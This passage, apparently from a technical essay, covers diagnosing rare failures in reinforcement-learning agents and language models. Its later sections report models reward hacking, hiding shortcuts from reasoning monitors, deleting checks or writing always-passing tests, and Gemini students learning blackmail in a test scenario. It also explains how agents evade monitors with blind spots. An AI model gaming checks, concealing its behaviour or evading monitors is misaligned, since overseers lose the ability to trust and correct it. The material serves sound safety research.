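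Separate estimates can also show that the reward isn't the cause of a problem. The trained lunar lander predicted its landing reward well until it touched down, and then its predictions went flat. The simulator delayed the reward for many steps, and the agent's observations stayed constant during that time, so they didn't indicate how soon the reward would come. When the observations also included the time since the lander stopped moving, the predictions improved markedly, with no change to the reward.

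An investigator who uses this method on a rare failure is relying on a neural network's estimates of the values, which can be wrong. In the lunar lander, the estimated value of the crash term sometimes rose above zero, although that term can only be a penalty. Such errors are likely to be worse in states the policy seldom visited during training. If the simulator allows it, running both actions from the saved state and adding up each term directly is therefore safer.

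The values also describe only the current policy, so they cannot show what the agent would do after retraining with other weights, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out. They do not show which term originally made the behaviour common, either. A bonus may have led the warehouse robot to circle early in training, when it seldom managed a delivery, but have little effect by the end. The investigator can check this by repeating the comparison on versions of the policy saved before, during and after the increase in the behaviour.

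### Behaviour that the reward ignores

The written reasoning of language models is a good test case for reward-neutral behaviour, because developers often reward only the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026) study why this reasoning can become ungrammatical, idiosyncratic or even unreadable in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They define *language drift* as the KL divergence between the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write and the distribution that the model produces, averaged over prompts.

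Their first theorem shows that a reward for correct answers places no limit on this drift. Suppose people use two equivalent wordings equally often, and the model is just as accurate with either. If the model uses the second wording once in 100 times, the drift is about 1.6. At once in a million times, it is 6.2. The drift grows without limit as the wording disappears, while the reward stays the same. Supervised training does limit the drift, because the penalty grows as the model becomes less likely to produce a wording found in its examples.

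The theorem shows that drift is possible under such a reward, not that training will produce it. Sullivan and Koller ran experiments to test whether it does, and found more drift with reinforcement learning than with supervised training when the task required reasoning that the starting model could not already produce. Separate training runs from the same model on the same data also developed different language. We would expect this from a reward-neutral behaviour, whereas a wording that the reward clearly favoured should tend to spread in most runs.

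But unusual language may have some effect on performance. Sullivan and Koller cite earlier work in which removing unreadable passages from a model's reasoning made its answers much worse. They also cite the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where a penalty for mixing English and Chinese made the reasoning easier to read but reduced performance. If strange text helps a model reach the right answer, a reward for right answers indirectly favours that text. The particular words could still be arbitrary, just as a private code can work with any symbols.

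Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without losing some performance. The proof supports that conclusion less than it might seem to, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. If people get a question wrong 10% of the time, a model that never does has infinite drift, however clearly it writes. They acknowledge that the answers alone could account for the drift in the proof, but reply that a model which reached correct answers from the reasoning that leads people to wrong ones would have changed what that reasoning means. That is a reasonable point about meaning, but it doesn't show that the text has to become unreadable.

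An investigator can test whether a trait is reward-neutral by comparing the rewards of rollouts with and without it from the same prompt or state. A small difference in one batch is weak evidence. Suppose a batch has 1,000 rollouts, 2% of them have the trait, and rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. Chance then typically changes the trait's share by about 0.0013 per unit of training time, while a real reward advantage of 0.05 changes it by only 0.0010. Chance effects partly cancel across batches, but the effect of a real advantage accumulates, so after 100 batches it is about seven times the typical effect of chance.

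If a behaviour becomes steadily more common but makes no difference to reward in the task where the investigator measured it, that is a reason to look at other tasks or settings in the same training run. The reward may favour the behaviour in one of those, and it can spread from there.

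## Deciding which cause is at work

By this stage an investigator may know that training rarely reached the state, that a forklift triggers the circling, and that a shaping term rewards it. All three can be true even if only one produced the behaviour. To decide between them, the investigator has to change one suspected cause while keeping the others the same. Several of these comparisons need only the existing policy, so they should come before any new training.

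### Comparing returns from the same state

Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* describes the classic version of this test. A helicopter controller trained in a simulator flies much worse than a human pilot. The fault could lie in the simulator, the training algorithm or the cost function (a reward with its sign reversed). If the controller flies well in the simulator and badly outside it, the simulator is at fault. Otherwise, the engineers score the human's flying with the same cost function. If the human scores better than the controller, the algorithm has failed to optimise the cost function; if not, the cost function measures the wrong thing.

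Rollouts with and without a rare behaviour should start from the same saved state, because an average over ordinary rollouts would hide the difference in return. The investigator restarts the warehouse robot beside the dock many times, lets it circle in half of the runs and makes it deliver in the other half. The investigator must score each run with the return used in training, including every shaping term and the same discount factor and treatment of time limits.

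Let $D$ be the average return from circling minus the average return from delivering. If $D$ is positive, the reward favours circling. If $D$ is negative, the reward favours delivering, and the policy has failed to learn this because of either a coverage failure or a learned condition. If $D$ is zero, circling is reward-neutral. Two steps from the dock, $D$ is about 14 points if there is no penalty for moving away, and about −11 if the policy loses half a point for each step away.

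Differences of this size are easy to detect. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, then 25 runs of each kind give $D$ a standard error of 2.8 points. Showing that two returns are equal is much harder. Detecting a 1-point difference with 80% probability takes about 1,600 runs of each kind, and even a difference that small can add up over a long training run.

With a language model, the investigator can compare the rewards of different answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI did for answers with and without goblins. The investigator can also make the comparison before training. Luo and colleagues scored the starting policy's own failures and predicted which would spread.

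### When the policy is clumsy at the alternative

The comparison can go wrong if the investigator forces only the first step towards the dock and then hands control back to the policy. Suppose the robot loses half a point for each step away from the dock, and the policy immediately goes back to circling. The two returns then differ by about half a point instead of 11, and circling looks almost reward-neutral.

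A policy's lack of skill can make the reward appear to be at fault. Suppose the robot has hardly ever docked beside a forklift and hits it in half of its attempts, which ends the run with a return of −20. The average return from trying to deliver is then $0.5 \times 10.9 - 0.5 \times 20$, or about −4.6, which is nearly 5 points worse than circling. A robot that could dock properly would earn 10.9 by delivering, much more than by circling.

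The investigator therefore needs a competent substitute to take over from this state. It could be a human operator, a hand-written controller, a policy from another seed that delivers from this state, or a policy trained from this state alone. The substitute should have only the information that the robot has. If a human operator can see on a screen that the dock is free and the robot cannot, the human's success shows that the task is possible, but not that this robot could have learned it.

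The clumsy result is still worth recording, because training compares the rollouts that the policy produces. If circling earns more reward than the robot's own attempts at delivery but less than a competent delivery, the reward and the lack of practice both contribute, and training will reinforce circling until the robot learns to dock. If circling earns more than both, the reward favours it outright. If it earns less than both, training would now discourage circling wherever the robot tried the alternative, which points to a coverage failure or a learned condition.

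If any method of delivery earns more reward than circling, on average over repeated runs, then circling is not the best choice under the reward. Failing to find such a method is much weaker evidence that circling is the best choice, since a better method may exist.

### Solving for the best policy

In a small environment, a computer can replace the competent driver. *Value iteration* starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly applies

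$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

until the values stop changing. (If an action can lead to several states, the formula uses the average of their values.) The actions that reach the maximum are the best actions under the training reward.

Jueng used this method to distinguish the 5-point pit, which the learner chose because it had explored too little, from the 20-point pit, which was the best choice under the reward.

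A state can have several equally good actions, so Jueng counted the learner's choice as correct if it matched any of them. These ties also help with diagnosis. If circling and delivering are both among the best actions in a state, circling is reward-neutral there.

The area around the dock may be small enough to solve exactly, even though the whole warehouse is too large. With 121 squares, four headings, a forklift that is present or absent, and up to 60 seconds remaining, there are 58,080 combinations, few enough for an ordinary computer. The model has to include the time remaining because the value of circling depends on it.

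If the policy that earns the most reward circles, the reward as written is at fault. If that policy doesn't circle, the reward may still have reinforced circling during training, just as it reinforced opening the wrong drawer in the robot's case.

### Sorting failures by perceived and true success

When a learned model supplies the reward, an investigator can compare the model's estimate of success with the robot's actual success. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch with rewards from a model that uses video to estimate progress towards a goal described in words. They compared their model, SOLE-R1, with others, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro, on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot.

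For each task, they plotted perceived success, based on the reward model's highest progress estimate, against true success, based on a reward the robot never received. They call a failure *reward hacking* if perceived success is high and true success is low, and *signal-limited* if both are low.

With GPT-5 and the Gemini models, most failures were reward hacking. With SOLE-R1, most were signal-limited. It usually recognised that the robot had not succeeded, but its scores were too flat or noisy to guide the robot to anything better. Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and gave each failure one main error:

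| Main error of the reward model | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

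Changes to SOLE-R1's training shifted failures from one type to the other. When its training videos contained no real failed robot attempts, reward hacking increased substantially, because the model gave too much credit to states that merely looked close to success. When it gave scores without first writing out its reasoning, more failures were signal-limited. These experiments changed only the reward model, so they are good evidence that the reward helped determine how the robots failed.

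Sorting rollouts by their highest progress score can misidentify the cause of a failure, because training adds up the reward at every step. A robot that hovers beside a handle at a moderate score could collect a large return without reaching a high score at any step, and the sort would then misclassify this reward effect as signal-limited. An investigator should instead use the total training reward and compare each failed rollout with a successful one from the same start.

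A signal-limited failure resembles a coverage failure because in both, the robot never practises the useful part of the task. In a signal-limited failure, this happens partly because the reward is flat, so a better reward may help more than extra practice.

Apparent successes also need checking. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a training system for language-model agents. The system audits suspicious high-reward rollouts and separates reward hacking from judge mistakes, environment errors and overly lenient scoring rules. Training can reinforce the behaviour in any of these cases, but each needs a different fix.

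### Ruling out a faulty machine

A rare failure may come from the machine that carries out the policy's actions rather than from the policy itself. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) considers machines that fail to carry out the actions their policies choose. The method uses the policy, a simulator and a record of the states the machine passed through. It scores, from 0 to 1, how likely a healthy machine would be to produce that record, and treats a score below some threshold as a sign of a fault.

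If neither the policy nor the environment is random, the investigator can replay the run in a simulator and look for the first step at which the record differs from the simulation. If either is random, a strange step may just be an unlikely one. Intermittent faults are even harder to diagnose. A wheel motor that sticks in one run in 333 would make the warehouse robot circle in three runs per thousand, with nothing wrong in its training. Natan and colleagues define these problems and provide test cases with deliberate faults in seven standard environments, but leave methods for the harder cases to later work.

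The replay should use the training simulator or the real machine, because a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what a robot would see next, can be misleading. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picked up a cloth and dropped it, while the world model showed it reaching for the basket instead. An investigator relying on that prediction would look for an error in planning when the problem was the grip.

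Zhang and colleagues tested seven world models. In a simulator of two-armed robots, the models mispredicted the frequencies of planning and execution failures by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. When a robot's success rate dropped sharply between two similar scenes, the world model understated the drop in 95.2% of cases. Even the model that best tracked overall success rates was poor at predicting the stage at which different policies failed.

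### Crossing the reward with practice

If more than one explanation remains possible, the investigator has to retrain the policy. Half of the new runs use the original reward, and half use a version that no longer rewards the behaviour. Within each half, some runs get the original amount of training in the rare state, and the others start 1% of their rollouts there. This gives four combinations, each run with several seeds. The investigator then tests every policy from the same saved states, none of which were used in training.

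The changed reward should remove the suspected incentive without adding a penalty for the behaviour, because a penalty for circling would reduce circling whatever its cause. For the warehouse robot, a suitable change is to subtract half a point for each step away from the dock. All runs should also have the same total amount of training, so that runs with extra practice in the rare state don't get more practice overall.

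In this table, "high" and "low" refer to how often the behaviour follows from the saved states. The last column gives the result of removing a suspected cue, such as the forklift, when testing the policies with the original reward and practice.

| Cause | Original reward, original practice | Original reward, extra practice | Changed reward, original practice | Changed reward, extra practice | Cue removed |
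|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage failure | High, often varies by seed | Low | High | Low | Little change |
| Reward effect | High | High or higher | Low | Low | Little change |
| Learned condition that costs reward | High | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Learned condition that the reward pays for | High | High or higher | Low | Low | Low |
| Lack of practice and reward, both necessary | High | Low | Low | Low | Little change |
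| Lack of practice or reward, either sufficient | High | High | High | Low | Little change |
| Reward-neutral behaviour | Varies by seed | Varies by seed | Varies by seed | Varies by seed | Little change |

Extra practice fixes both a coverage failure and a learned condition that lowers reward, so the two differ only in the last column, which covers the feature-swapping test on the original policies.

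In Jueng's 5-point pit, the reward and a lack of practice are both necessary for the failure. The table describes only clear cases. If two causes each produce some failures, repairing one cause will remove only some of the failures.

Before training starts, the investigator should write down which result each explanation predicts. The automated system in *FARL* does this for its own experiments, recording what will change, what will stay fixed, the seeds, and the amount of training. It then checks that the intended code ran before interpreting the result.

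A single test at the end of training may mislead. In a grid game, one of the same system's designs succeeded in 79.9% of attempts after 75,000 steps but in 5.2% after 300,000. Another design's success rate rose from 8.0% early in training to 99.5% at 150,000 steps. Testing saved versions from several points in training guards against this. The learning algorithm also matters. With the same reward, observations and exploration, a different learner and settings raised completion from 20% to 100%, so a result from the crossed experiment applies only to the learner it used.

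Retraining from the beginning takes a lot of compute. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses less by copying a partly trained policy, along with its value network and the state of its training algorithm. It trains each copy briefly under a different reward and scores all the copies on the same measure. Since the copies share a history, differences in initial weights or earlier exploration cannot explain why their scores differ.

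The copies should ideally start from a version of the policy saved shortly before the behaviour spread. A policy copied much earlier may be too weak to reach the states in which the rewards differ. On a cabinet-opening task, comparisons early in training were unstable or favoured a reward for easy first steps, while later comparisons consistently favoured a different reward. Copies made after the behaviour has spread can show whether the reward sustains it, but not how it began, because they have already acquired it.

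### The warehouse robot worked through

The following counts are invented. An investigator trains six robots in each combination and starts each one 200 times beside a free dock with a forklift next to it. Each count is the number of a robot's 200 runs that end in circling.

| Reward and practice | Six seeds | Total of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward, original practice | 196, 0, 191, 3, 188, 194 | 772 (64.3%) |
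| Original reward, extra practice | 198, 197, 195, 199, 196, 198 | 1,183 (98.6%) |
| Changed reward, original practice | 2, 0, 5, 1, 41, 3 | 52 (4.3%) |
| Changed reward, extra practice | 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 3 (0.3%) |
| Original reward, original practice, forklift removed for the test | 4, 0, 2, 1, 6, 3 | 16 (1.3%) |

The robots with extra practice provide the clearest evidence. All six with the original reward circled in at least 97% of runs, and all six with the changed reward circled in at most 1%. If the reward made no difference, such a complete separation would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time, because only two of the 924 ways to divide 12 robots into two groups of six produce it.

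Extra practice did not stop the circling under the original reward, so a coverage failure cannot be the main cause. Removing the forklift stopped almost all of the circling. The best match in the table is a learned condition, in which the robots circle when they see a forklift and the reward strengthens that response.

Two of the six robots with the original reward and practice hardly circled, probably because they never discovered the loop. These data don't establish that extra practice raised the rate from 64% to 99%, because the six original rates vary so much that the 34-point increase has a standard error of 20 points. Treating all 1,200 runs as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 points and make the increase look certain.

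One robot with the changed reward and original practice still circled 41 times. Extra practice may have fixed a small coverage failure in that case, but one seed is weak evidence. By the $3/n$ bound, a robot that never circled in 200 runs could still circle in up to 1.5% of runs, so the zeros don't show that circling has disappeared.

### How many trials and how many seeds

The saved states make this experiment affordable because the behaviour is common there. It is much harder to compare rates in ordinary use. To detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing a real fall) in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of trials needed in each arm is

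$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} .$$

An investigator would need about 11,700 trials per arm to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 0.4% to 0.2%. With 1,000 trials per arm, they would expect four failures before the change and two after it, and would detect the improvement only about one time in eight.

Even 11,700 trials show only that one policy fails less often than another. If each arm contains a single policy, the difference could come from the seeds instead of the reward. Suppose the true failure rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both arms, and the investigator runs $m$ trials on each policy. The number of seeds needed per arm is then

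$$K \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\,2\sigma^2 + \big(p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big)/m\,\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} .$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.2 percentage points, the investigator needs 24 seeds with 1,500 trials each, or 17 seeds with 11,700 trials each. Even with unlimited trials, the investigator needs 16 seeds, because more trials cannot remove the differences between training runs.

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured these sources of variation in a small grid game where an agent must pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of agent with 30 seeds each and replayed every finished policy three more times. Extra evaluations helped little, since detecting a true gap of 5 points in final success would take 43 pairs of seeds with one evaluation per policy and 36 pairs with three.

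Repeated evaluations helped much more when the measure was a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. Replaying the same saved policies changed that verdict for 8 of 30 agents, and with three evaluations, detecting a 10-point gap took 46 seeds instead of 93. A small pilot can show which kind of variation dominates. Adding start states can also matter, because more seeds or trials won't show whether a result holds beyond the states tested.

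Three seeds can give similar results by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds in each of eight environments. In two of them, the first three seeds happened to give similar results, so the uncertainty was larger with all 20 seeds than with those three.

The same caution applies to language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that results varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error bar suggests. Verma's rule in *What Broke & Why* (2026) is that one seed can be enough to measure a property of a single model over many prompts, but not to claim that a change in training improved accuracy by two points.

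Using the same seeds in each arm of the experiment can reduce the number of runs needed. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), this works if runs that share a seed tend to do well or badly together, but doesn't help if their results are unrelated. Two robots trained with different rewards may soon have different experiences even with the same seed, so the gain could be small.

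### When a changed reward leads to different states

The main objection to the crossed experiment is that changing the reward also changes where the robot goes. If the new reward brings the robot to the dock more often, the robot gets more practice beside forklifts. That practice might stop the circling, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the old reward had caused it.

Reveron-Fonseca's study shows how easily one change to an agent can introduce another. Agents with a memory beat agents without one by 25 points, and did better on 29 of 30 seeds. But a memory also lets an agent count the steps left before the time limit. In a follow-up on new maps, agents with a memory succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 65% for a network of the same size without one. Giving the memoryless network the time step as an input raised its success rate to 92%. The original difference was repeatable,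 but memory of past scenes explained little of it.

Testing every robot from the same start states fixes $d(s)$, the share of runs that arrive in each state, in the formula for the overall rate. Any remaining difference in that rate must then come from what the robots do after they start. But this test cannot undo differences in what the robots practised during training.

The runs with extra practice make the numbers of visits to the rare state nearly equal. Suppose a robot trained with the original reward reaches that state 10 times during training, and one trained with the changed reward reaches it 30 times. If both also get 10,000 practice starts there, the totals are 10,010 and 10,030, so a large difference in circling between them is very unlikely to come from the number of visits. The robots can still have different experiences after each start, so the investigator should log visits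 and actions in every run.

An investigator could run a stricter test by training two learners on the same recorded steps, scored with the original reward for one and the changed reward for the other. Neither reward could then affect which states appear in the data. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the design that this test would adapt, in which one agent acts and a second, passive agent learns only from the data that the first generates. But passive learning is difficult in itself, as the title suggests, and a passive learner may fail in ways that the original robot never did.

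How much the objection matters depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know whether a new reward will stop the circling can count any effect that works through practice, since the deployed robot will benefit from it too. An investigator who wants to know whether the old reward favoured circling has to separate the effect of practice from the effect of the incentive, and comparing returns from the same state is a more direct way to answer that question.

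### When retraining costs too much

Four combinations with six seeds each require 24 training runs. That is reasonable for a simulated robot but unrealistic for the largest language models, where even one extra full run may cost too much. Developers of these models have to rely more on comparing rewards for the same prompt and on changing one feature of the prompt at a time.

Developers can still run part of the crossed experiment by copying a saved model and training the copies briefly, with and without the suspected reward term. This tests whether the term currently makes the behaviour more common. They can also easily give the model extra practice by starting it from saved prompts and partial answers. If they have only one original training run, though, they can't tell how often another seed would have produced the same behaviour. Training several copies of one saved model doesn't solve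 this, because the copies share its history.

Developers can run the full experiment with many seeds on smaller models. But a small model may never learn a behaviour that a larger one learns easily, so if it doesn't reproduce the problem, that is only weak evidence about the large model. If it does, and the behaviour disappears only when the reward changes, developers can use a short run to test whether changing the reward also removes the behaviour from the large model.

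## Removing the behaviour and checking the repair

A repair that works for one cause can make the behaviour more common if the cause is different. An engineer should therefore diagnose the cause before choosing a repair, and then test the repaired policy as if it were new.

### Matching the repair to the cause

To repair a coverage failure, the engineer should give the policy more practice in the neglected states. The engineer can reuse the restarts from the diagnosis but should vary them more, for example by changing the forklift's position and the time remaining. After practising on one kind of ring, the Go programs were still vulnerable to attacks that used slightly different rings. Some of the practice should continue until training ends, because a policy can forget how to handle states it no longer visits.

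If the reward favours circling, more practice teaches the robot to circle. In the invented counts above, robots given extra practice with the original reward circled in 98.6% of runs. If circling does not affect the reward, more practice neither encourages nor discourages it, and the rate will probably drift.

Removing a learned condition requires training scenes where the cue is present but following it reduces the reward. The simplified robot from earlier had a weight of 3 on the forklift, whose signal was also 3, and a weight of 1 on the lamp that lights up when the dock is busy. Suppose the engineer adds scenes with a busy dock and no forklift. Training raises the lamp's weight to about 10, and the robot learns to wait when the lamp is lit. But nothing in those scenes lowers the forklift's weight, so the robot still loops in 98% of runs with a forklift beside a free dock. To lower that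 weight, the engineer has to add scenes with a forklift and a free dock.

Breaking the link can make the behaviour more common if the reward function rewards looping. The robot then learns that looping earns more reward than delivering even when the dock is free, and it may start looping without waiting for a forklift. A behaviour that occurred in three runs per thousand could then occur in most of them.

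To fix a reward effect, the engineer changes or removes the term that rewards the behaviour, for instance by subtracting half a point for each step away from the dock. This does little for a coverage failure, because the robot still reaches the bad state only ten times in training. Removing a shaping term can even create a coverage failure if the robot needed that term to find the dock. If the robot circles because of a learned condition that already lowers its reward, a larger delivery bonus only strengthens an incentive that it seldom discovers.

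A reward-neutral behaviour needs an explicit constraint, since the reward gives training no reason to avoid it. Let $C$ be the share of rollouts that contain the behaviour and $d$ the highest share the engineer will accept. A common method subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the return of each such rollout and adjusts it during training by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big),$$

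where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty grows while the behaviour is too common and shrinks once it is rare enough. For a rare behaviour, the engineer should measure $C$ from the saved states, because most batches of ordinary rollouts would contain no cases at all.

A small penalty will stop the circling if it is neutral. If circling earns 14 points more than delivering, the penalty must reach about 14 before delivering becomes the better choice. A penalty that keeps growing is therefore a sign that the behaviour was not neutral. If the circling comes from a coverage failure, the constraint may stop it without teaching the robot to dock, so the robot might stand still instead.

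An engineer can also override the unwanted action with a rule outside the policy. This works quickly whatever the cause, provided that the rule detects the behaviour, but the policy will still take the action wherever the rule doesn't apply.

### Why the behaviour can outlast its source

Removing a reward term changes what later training reinforces, but the behaviour remains encoded in the policy's parameters. If the alternatives now earn more reward, further training should reduce the behaviour, though slowly in states the policy rarely visits. If they earn the same reward, the reward gives no pressure to reduce it. Suppose a language model learned to overuse a word because a bonus favoured it. Without the bonus, answers with and without the word score equally, so the reward does not push the word back to its old frequency. Restarting from a version saved before the behaviour spread is safer,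 if one exists.

The behaviour can also return through other training data, which is one way OpenAI's models could pass on their creature metaphors. Filtering the data often works poorly. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal report from June 2026, examines why. It studies *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on example answers, often written by another model called the *teacher*. A companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, explains why the team is interested in this stage of training.

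The researchers studied three traits of Google's Gemini models:

- Negative emotion, which they measured by repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong and rating the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion, or doubting that the year is really 2026, which they measured with 800 requests to summarise documents from that year.
- Blackmail, in a contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity for it.

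Researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of answers to 10,000 prompts. The prompts came from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, which showed neither date confusion nor blackmail after its own fine-tuning. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained Flash model showed both traits. The traits did not persist when the answers came from the original Olmo data or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Because the prompts were the same each time, the answers must have made the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts to Olmo's, and the source of the answers had little effect on it.

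The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts for which either teacher's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected 540 prompts for which either answer involved role-play. They compared dropping these prompts with switching the teacher, and both traits followed the same pattern:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
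|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo answers | Largely absent |
| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | Largely absent |
| Dropped | Gemini answers | Present |

Dropping the prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect, while switching the answers to those same prompts removed the trait. Switched answers train the student to respond differently in such situations. Dropping the prompts leaves a gap in the training data, much like the one that causes a coverage failure, and the student generalises to those situations from nearby examples in the remaining Gemini answers.

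Google DeepMind considered seven explanations for the failure of filters, and the experiments count against several of them:

1. Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter and grow into stronger forms. This remains possible.
2. The trait passes through *subliminal learning*. In the example from Anthropic's account of subliminal learning, a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and another model trained on those lists came to prefer owls. The effect is known from teachers and students that began with the same weights, and these two did not.
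3. Fine-tuning teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts everything it learned about Gemini in pretraining. A simple version of this predicts that all three traits should move together, which they didn't.
4. The model infers from the remaining answers what sort of assistant would write them, and that sort of assistant has the trait. This also remains possible. When the researchers mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share from Gemini, which they count as mild support.
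5. The prompts never settle how to behave in the test situation, so the model falls back on its pretraining. This cannot explain why the teacher mattered for date confusion and blackmail, but it might explain negative emotion.
6. Some prompts produce the trait whatever the answers. The same evidence counts against this for date confusion and blackmail.
7. Pretraining fixes the trait, and no fine-tuning can change it. The other teachers' answers did change two of the traits, so this is wrong for those two.

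Blackmail may also have several sources. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts about harmful requests, less than 1% of the data, were enough to raise the rate of blackmail. An investigator who removed one source might therefore see no improvement and wrongly conclude that that source had no effect.

These results are preliminary and come from one student model. Part of the reason Olmo doesn't blackmail may be that it rarely notices the opportunity. But the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed it only slightly less often than the other students and was the least likely to act on it, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain the difference between teachers. The practical advice for repairing a model is to replace bad answers with good answers to the same prompts instead of just deleting the bad ones.

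### When a penalty hides the behaviour

Engineers often try to suppress a behaviour by having a *monitor* detect it and subtracting a penalty. Suppose the behaviour earns $g$ points more than the alternative, the monitor catches it with probability $q$, and the penalty is $P$. The behaviour still pays whenever

$$g > qP.$$

If circling earns 14 points more than delivering and the penalty is 30, a monitor that misses half the cases at random is good enough, because the expected penalty of $0.5 \times 30 = 15$ points is larger than the 14-point gain.

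Systematic misses are much more harmful. Suppose the monitor detects full circles but not driving back and forth in a straight line. Moving one step towards the dock and one step away earns half a point every two steps, so it is worth about 25 points, the same as circling. The robot can avoid even a penalty of 3,000 by switching to this movement. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses incentives of this kind for language-model agents and concludes that more training can reduce safety, because the agent gets better at evading the monitor.

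A penalty can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without stopping the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

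Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. It also states, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Tracking the model's vocabulary would have shown a large improvement even though the problem got worse.

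In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the system that set the reward, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway because shortcuts earned reward. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

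### Confining the behaviour to removable parameters

If a developer cannot write a correct reward and the monitor has blind spots, another option is to let the model learn the behaviour in a removable part of the network. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called GRAFT. It adds two sets of new neurons to a language model, one for behaviour to keep and one for behaviour to discard, and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The model trains with both sets switched on. If the monitor flags an answer as a reward hack, the update changes only the discard set; otherwise, it changes both. After training, the researchers remove the discard set.

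The monitor never changes the reward, so an undetected hack earns no more than a detected one and the model has no incentive to hide hacks. To preserve this, the researchers double the update from each flagged answer, because it changes only half of the new neurons. Without the doubling, training would reinforce detected hacks less than undetected ones, which would indirectly penalise detection. The researchers also exclude flagged answers from the average against which training compares the others, because high-scoring hacks would raise it and make honest answers look worse than average.

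In the main test, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It returned both its solution and the code that tested the solution. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, which the monitor caught. It could also delete the check that it used each number once or swap in an easier puzzle, and the monitor caught neither.

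With no countermeasure, the model cheated with trivial tests in most of its answers. Penalising these tests eliminated them, but the model learned to delete the check instead, which it did about 26% of the time. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The monitor for trivial tests did not detect the deletions, so a developer relying on it alone would have seen no hacks.

With GRAFT, the model used trivial tests in up to 38% of answers while both sets of neurons were on. After the researchers removed the discard set, it cheated in 1.6% of answers, counting all three kinds of cheating, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before in a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible. When the researchers updated both sets on every answer and then removed one, the model still cheated about 22% of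 the time, so most of the benefit came from routing the updates.

GRAFT seems to have worked here partly because the model had no reason to explore. Trivial tests already earned full reward, so the undetected hacks offered no extra reward and never became common. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in some smaller experiments GRAFT also removed undetected hacks that the model kept producing during training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the discard set may absorb what those hacks share with the detected ones, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

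They also tried a supervised version on Qwen3-32B, using recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts were hacks, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods produced few hacks, and it was unclear whether GRAFT had an advantage. They trained only one model with each method.

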